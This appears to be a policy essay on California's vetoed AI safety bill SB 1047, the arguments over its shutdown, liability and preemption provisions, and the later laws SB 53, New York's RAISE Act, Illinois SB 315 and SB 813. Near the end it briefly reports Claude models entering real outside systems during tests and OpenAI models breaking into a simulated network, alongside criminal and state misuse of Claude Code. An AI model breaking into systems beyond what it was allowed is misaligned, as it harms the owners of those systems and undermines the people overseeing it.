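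The final text limited the shutdown requirement to covered models and derivatives "controlled by a developer", so developers did not have to be able to stop copies that other people had downloaded. Some critics continued to object. On 19 August, THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) quoted one who said that the bill did not explain how a shutdown could work once a third party had downloaded a model. Brookings later listed the scope of the kill switch among the provisions that opponents had misrepresented. That criticism is fair for what opponents said after the amendments, but harsh on Li and Lofgren, who had objected before the bill was amended.

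Lessig compared the shutdown duty to a rule that electrical grids must have circuit breakers, and asked whether anyone would want a developer to leave a model running while it caused mass casualties. The comparison fits models that a developer hosts on its own computers, whose customers already depend on a company that can cut them off. A separate provision could also have affected some users of open models. It would have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down the machines of any customer who used enough computing power to train a covered model, even if the customer was only running a downloaded one.

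The argument about liability for misuse is more serious. Mark Surman, president of Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, told Roll Call that a developer could run the proper safety tests and still be liable if somebody else modified its model and caused harm. Lessig replied that misuse alone would create no liability. The bill's final text supports Lessig. It required developers only to take reasonable care, and they would be liable only if their own handling of the model had contributed to the harm.

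The bill's duty of reasonable care extended to covered derivatives, including copies that the developer no longer controlled. A developer's safety protocol had to assess the risks of later modifications, including fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards. A company that hosts a dangerous model can block certain requests, watch for abuse and close accounts, but it cannot do any of this for copies downloaded after it publishes the weights. The same model might therefore pose an unreasonable risk under the bill as a download but not as a hosted service.

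Supporters of SB 1047 partly accepted the objection about open models. In *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, on their website, they said that a developer could open-source a covered model as long as it tested the model and made a reasonable determination about its safety. Bengio wrote that for open models much more advanced than those of 2024, compliance would "not be a trivial box-checking exercise". He thought a democratic process, rather than the most reckless company, should decide how much risk was acceptable. He cited an open model that people were using on a massive scale to generate child pornography. The example shows why a release is hard to undo, but SB 1047 would not have prevented this harm because the bill did not address harms of that kind or scale.

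Lofgren had cited a July report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, which advised against restricting open models for the time being and recommended monitoring them. Lessig, who mistakenly attributed the report to NIST, answered that nothing in the bill would "restrict access" to models. That was an overstatement, because a ban on releasing dangerous models does restrict access to them. Li's prediction that the bill would "shackle" open development was also overstated, since the bill would not have affected any model then available for download. The remaining disagreement is about future models that are safe enough to host but too dangerous to publish, for which the bill would have put public safety ahead of openness.

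### A matter for Congress

OpenAI (2024), which would have been subject to the bill, opposed it in a letter to Wiener on 21 August, signed by its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. Without dismissing the risks, the company argued that weapons of mass destruction were a national security matter, and that federal defence, intelligence and standards agencies had expertise that California lacked. If states competed with these agencies for scarce specialists, it said, both would be weaker. Kwon wanted states to deal with deepfakes and bias in hiring, and warned that a "patchwork of state laws" would slow innovation.

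Lofgren and Eshoo had made a similar argument two days earlier. It carried some weight because they had defended California's privacy and clean air laws against federal preemption. On AI, however, they thought the national interest was strong enough for the state to defer to Congress, and they said only the federal government could negotiate with other countries. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in its *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), called the bill premature on 22 August and said it would duplicate federal efforts.

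The professors had agreed that federal rules would be better but argued that Congress was too gridlocked to pass them. Wiener told Lofgren that, apart from banning TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology law "since computers used floppy disks", and the San Francisco Chronicle (2024) reported that he gave the eight members the same answer. He told OpenAI that by its reasoning California would never have passed its data privacy law, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024).

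Wiener also said that OpenAI had not criticised "a single provision" and had acknowledged that the core provisions were reasonable and workable. The first claim is nearly right, since Kwon objected to who would enforce the safety protocols but not to their contents. The second is inaccurate, because Kwon wrote only that OpenAI supported the intent behind some provisions.

OpenAI's own examples support the professors' case better than Wiener's jokes about floppy disks do. Kwon named three federal bills that the company supported. He said one would give congressional backing to the US AI Safety Institute, another would widen access to research computing, and the third would fund AI education. He described none of them as requiring developers to test their models. Kwon also relied on President Biden's executive order and on voluntary commitments. Lessig pointed out that Donald Trump had promised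 to remove the Biden administration's protections if elected, and he called SB 1047 a "backstop".

The bill itself contained a better reply to calls for federal regulation than any the professors gave. Under its final text, it would not apply where federal law preempted it, and its safety duties would not apply where they strictly conflicted with a federal contract. Developers would also have had to consider guidance from the federal AI Safety Institute. Congress could therefore have replaced California's rules at any time, and the state would have had rules in the meantime. But other states might still have passed laws with different thresholds and audits, creating a patchwork. California would also have lacked access to classified intelligence about weapons. The final text reserved one of nine seats on the Board of Frontier Models for an expert on such weapons, but federal agencies have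 far greater resources in this area.

Members of Congress who told California to wait for them took on some responsibility for acting. After the veto, Lofgren said in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024) that Congress and the administration were "both moving on AI governance". Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wrote to the members who had asked for the veto, urging them to lead on the parts of SB 1047 they had said they supported. MacKenzie writes in *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto* that the group wanted Congress to pass whistleblower protections, which Lofgren had endorsed in her first letter.

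## Newsom's veto, and the evidence and laws that followed

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 because he objected to the bill's design, but he accepted much of what the professors said about the risks and the state's role. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur". He wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols and that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. He adopted neither of the opponents' two arguments against the whole idea of the bill. LeCun thought that its supporters exaggerated what AI would soon be able to do, and Lofgren and OpenAI wanted to leave catastrophic risks to Congress.

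### The governor's reasons

Newsom objected mainly that the bill selected models by computing power and cost rather than by the actual risks they posed. Wiener had added the $100 million threshold to reassure start-ups, and the professors had cited it as proof that the bill would spare nearly all of them. Newsom thought the threshold left a gap in the bill's protection. Smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous", he wrote, and a law that ignored them could give the public "a false sense of security".

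His prediction about smaller models proved fairly accurate. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones in mathematics and programming. Its underlying model had used roughly 3 × 10^24 operations in training, about a thirtieth of SB 1047's threshold. The bill would have been hard to adapt to such models, because no agency could have lowered its cost threshold.

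But danger from small models is a reason to regulate them as well as large ones. President Biden's 2023 executive order had shown one way to do this, setting a much lower reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Large general models are also likely to reach many dangerous capabilities first, so testing them gives some warning of what cheaper models may do later. The "false sense of security" would be harmful if people stopped worrying about small models once the bill became law, but Newsom gave no evidence that they would. He had signed more than a dozen AI bills in the previous 30 days, each aimed at particular risks, and did not suggest that those would mislead anyone.

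Newsom also complained that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, while it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system. Considering the setting makes sense for a program that screens job applicants, because the harm depends on where an employer uses it, but it makes less sense for weapons, since someone who wants help with a pathogen can ask a general-purpose chatbot. The complaint about basic functions was misleading, because the bill would have required developers to assess a model for critical harm, not to approve each use of it separately.

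Newsom's last reason was that regulation needed "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He did not explain what this would contain, but he mentioned guidance from the federal AI Safety Institute and his own agencies' studies of threats to infrastructure. The request was reasonable, but much of the evidence about frontier models comes from tests inside the companies, and SB 1047 would have made those companies test their models and keep detailed records. Mowshowitz replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the bill mostly required a company to have a policy, disclose it and follow it.

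Wiener called the veto a "setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations", according to GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s AI safety bill*. In a release on the California State Senate website, Calvin called the veto an "unnecessary and dangerous gamble with the public's safety".

### The forecast for August 2025

The professors had predicted that removing the bill's basic measures would look like an even clearer mistake within a year. The veto removed all of them. That year ended on 7 August 2025, the day OpenAI released GPT-5.

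By then, developers were reporting dangers they had not reported in 2024. OpenAI wrote in February 2025 that its models were on the verge of giving novices meaningful help creating known biological threats. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution in July with ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer. Neither company had shown that a novice could build a weapon this way, but both acted because they could not rule it out, which is roughly the approach to risk that the letter had recommended.

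The clearest evidence on cyberattacks came slightly too late for the forecast. At the end of August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its programming agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. In November it described a spying campaign against about 30 targets, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, and said Claude had done most of the work. Capabilities kept growing in 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) described how Claude models had entered real outside systems during tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network.

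None of these reports described a critical harm as the bill defined it, but they are evidence that models became more capable of contributing to one.

SB 1047 would probably have changed little in these cases. OpenAI and Anthropic made their biological findings under voluntary policies. The bill addressed misuse like the thefts and the spying only on a far larger scale. The break-ins happened during tests, and the bill expressly let developers use even a dangerous model internally for evaluation, though it might have obliged Anthropic to report the break-ins as safety incidents.

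SB 1047 could have mattered more at companies that disclosed less. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, weeks before it published a model card, which describes a model and its tests. Elon Musk's xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its card in August. The bill would have required developers it covered to have a public protocol before they began training. But it did not require a full public report of the test results, so it would have supplied only part of what was missing.

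Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025. In June, his administration changed the name of the AI Safety Institute, whose guidance Newsom had cited, to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Lessig had defended SB 1047 as a backstop against this kind of reversal.

The forecast was therefore right about the systems, and the case for some law had become stronger. Whether the veto looked worse depends on what the bill would have prevented, and the year produced little evidence about that. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan give a further reason for caution in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that changes in people and organisations will do more to determine how fast AI's effects arrive. They call the resilience of society the most neglected defence against AI risks. If they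 are right, the risk of catastrophe does not rise as much as models' capabilities do, and hospitals or power companies that can withstand an attack may matter as much as a developer's protocol. This is compatible with regulating developers, but it counts against treating each new capability as proof that SB 1047 was the right law.

### SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to advise on new rules. Li, who had opposed SB 1047, led the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, and Jennifer Chayes, a computer scientist at Berkeley. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* came out in June 2025, with Bommasani among its lead writers. It recommended public disclosure of safety practices, third-party assessment, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting incidents. It was more favourable than Newsom had been to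 thresholds based on computing power, and advised combining computing power with other measures.

Wiener used the report to shape SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Russell supported. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. The law requires major AI companies to publicly disclose their safety protocols, as Nolan (2025) reported in *California governor signs landmark AI safety law*, but it omits several of SB 1047's main requirements.

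| | SB 1047, final text (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing power | Over 10^26 operations; most duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Protocol | Due before training, with a redacted version for the public | Public "frontier AI framework", which the company must follow |
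| Audit | Independent audit every year from 2026 | No requirement |
| Shutdown | Required for models under the developer's control | No requirement |
| Liability | Duty to take reasonable care against critical harm; the state could sue for damages | No new duty of care; existing law still applies |
| Whistleblowers | All employees, plus contractors and unpaid advisers working on critical risks | Employees responsible for managing critical safety risks |
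| Penalties | Up to 10 per cent of computing cost, then 30 per cent; for most duties, only after harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation, even if nobody has come to harm |

The threshold in the first row is hard to reconcile with the veto message. Newsom had objected to a threshold based on a model's scale, but he then signed SB 53, which used the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The new law replaced the model's cost with the company's revenue, which is no better a measure of the model's danger. It still did not cover small specialised models or test whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. SB 53 partly met his demand for adaptability by requiring the state's technology department to recommend updates every year (California Governor's Office, 2025). But the biggest change was in how much the law required of companies, which suggests that this burden mattered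 more to the veto than Newsom acknowledged in his message.

SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, is close to the smaller law the company had proposed in July 2024. Companies decide what their frameworks contain, and the state can punish them for breaking their commitments or misleading the public. They have 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, the period Anthropic had asked for, or 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law does not include Anthropic's proposal for shared liability for a catastrophe.

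SB 53 is the stricter law in one respect, because a large company that publishes no framework can face a fine before anyone is harmed. But the maximum fine is small for a company with revenue above $500 million, and no provision expressly forbids releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI said it had complied and considered the relevant wording ambiguous. The dispute was an early test of holding companies to their own promises. Companies can write their own rules loosely, which leaves the state to argue over what they meant.

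### Auditors return

New York followed in December 2025, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The legislature had passed a version that barred companies from releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, as SB 1047 would have. Hochul negotiated amendments that removed that ban and made the act similar to SB 53, though the act kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

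Illinois then restored the outside audit that SB 53 had left out. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must confirm that a company is following its own safety framework (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026). Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and the audits begin in January 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The version of SB 1047 that the professors endorsed had the same start date, while the version that Newsom vetoed had January 2026.

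California moved more slowly. On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, and a companion bill, AB 1405. SB 813 gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called them "effectively super-auditors", able to judge whether a system does more than the law requires. These auditors may take payment from the companies they assess, but the payment cannot depend on the result.

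The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, expressly states that developers do not have to hire an auditor, and Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls the framework voluntary in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. A company that does undergo an audit under the new standards can use it as evidence in a lawsuit, though a court need not treat it as conclusive. AB 1405 regulates the auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405*, from January 2029 nobody may sell an audit of compliance with the state's AI laws without joining a public register, and auditors must meet standards of independence. SB 1047 would have required audits before the state had to finish its rules for auditors, whereas California is now regulating auditors first and has not yet required audits.

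All four professors had backed SB 813 in 2025. The bill was then more generous to developers, since an early version offered certified developers a defence against injury claims. Their support still shows a change of emphasis. In August 2024 they had listed self-assessment among the features that made SB 1047 light, and less than a year and a half later they were supporting outside assessment. The two positions are easier to reconcile if self-assessment was a concession to get a first law passed than if it was a merit. Bengio's distrust of the companies had not softened by October 2026, when Transformer ran an article headed "Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'".

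### Congress and preemption

The professors were right to expect little from Congress. In the two years after the veto, it passed no law requiring developers to test frontier models or publish safety protocols, and much of the federal debate was about whether to stop the states from doing so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Trump signed an executive order against such laws on 11 December. California had the most to lose because it had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

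An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) found that six months after the order, states were increasingly regulating AI anyway, often with narrower bills than those that governors had vetoed. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state laws that imposed "undue burdens". It argued that states should not regulate AI development at all, because this was "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that affected foreign policy and national security. This argument, quoted in Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, closely resembles OpenAI's case against SB 1047.

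In June two members of the House, California Republican Jay Obernolte and Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft that would have suspended state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July they introduced a federal safety bill, the FRONTIER Act. Obernolte's office, in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, called it a uniform national standard for transparency, auditing and reporting of catastrophic risk. Anthropic circulated a rival draft, which Politico published in October.

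Hashim (2026) compared the two in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. Both would require third parties to assess models for catastrophic risk, a job SB 1047 had left to developers, and both would override SB 53, RAISE and the Illinois law. The FRONTIER Act sets standards for the evaluators, but Anthropic's draft would let them certify themselves. The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal court to block a dangerous model under Anthropic's draft, and the court would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators. The draft would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin, by then at the advocacy group Encode, argued that this could make a dangerous model harder to block than under existing law. Anthropic's head of federal affairs conceded that the preemption wording was "not precise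 enough" and said the company would revise it.
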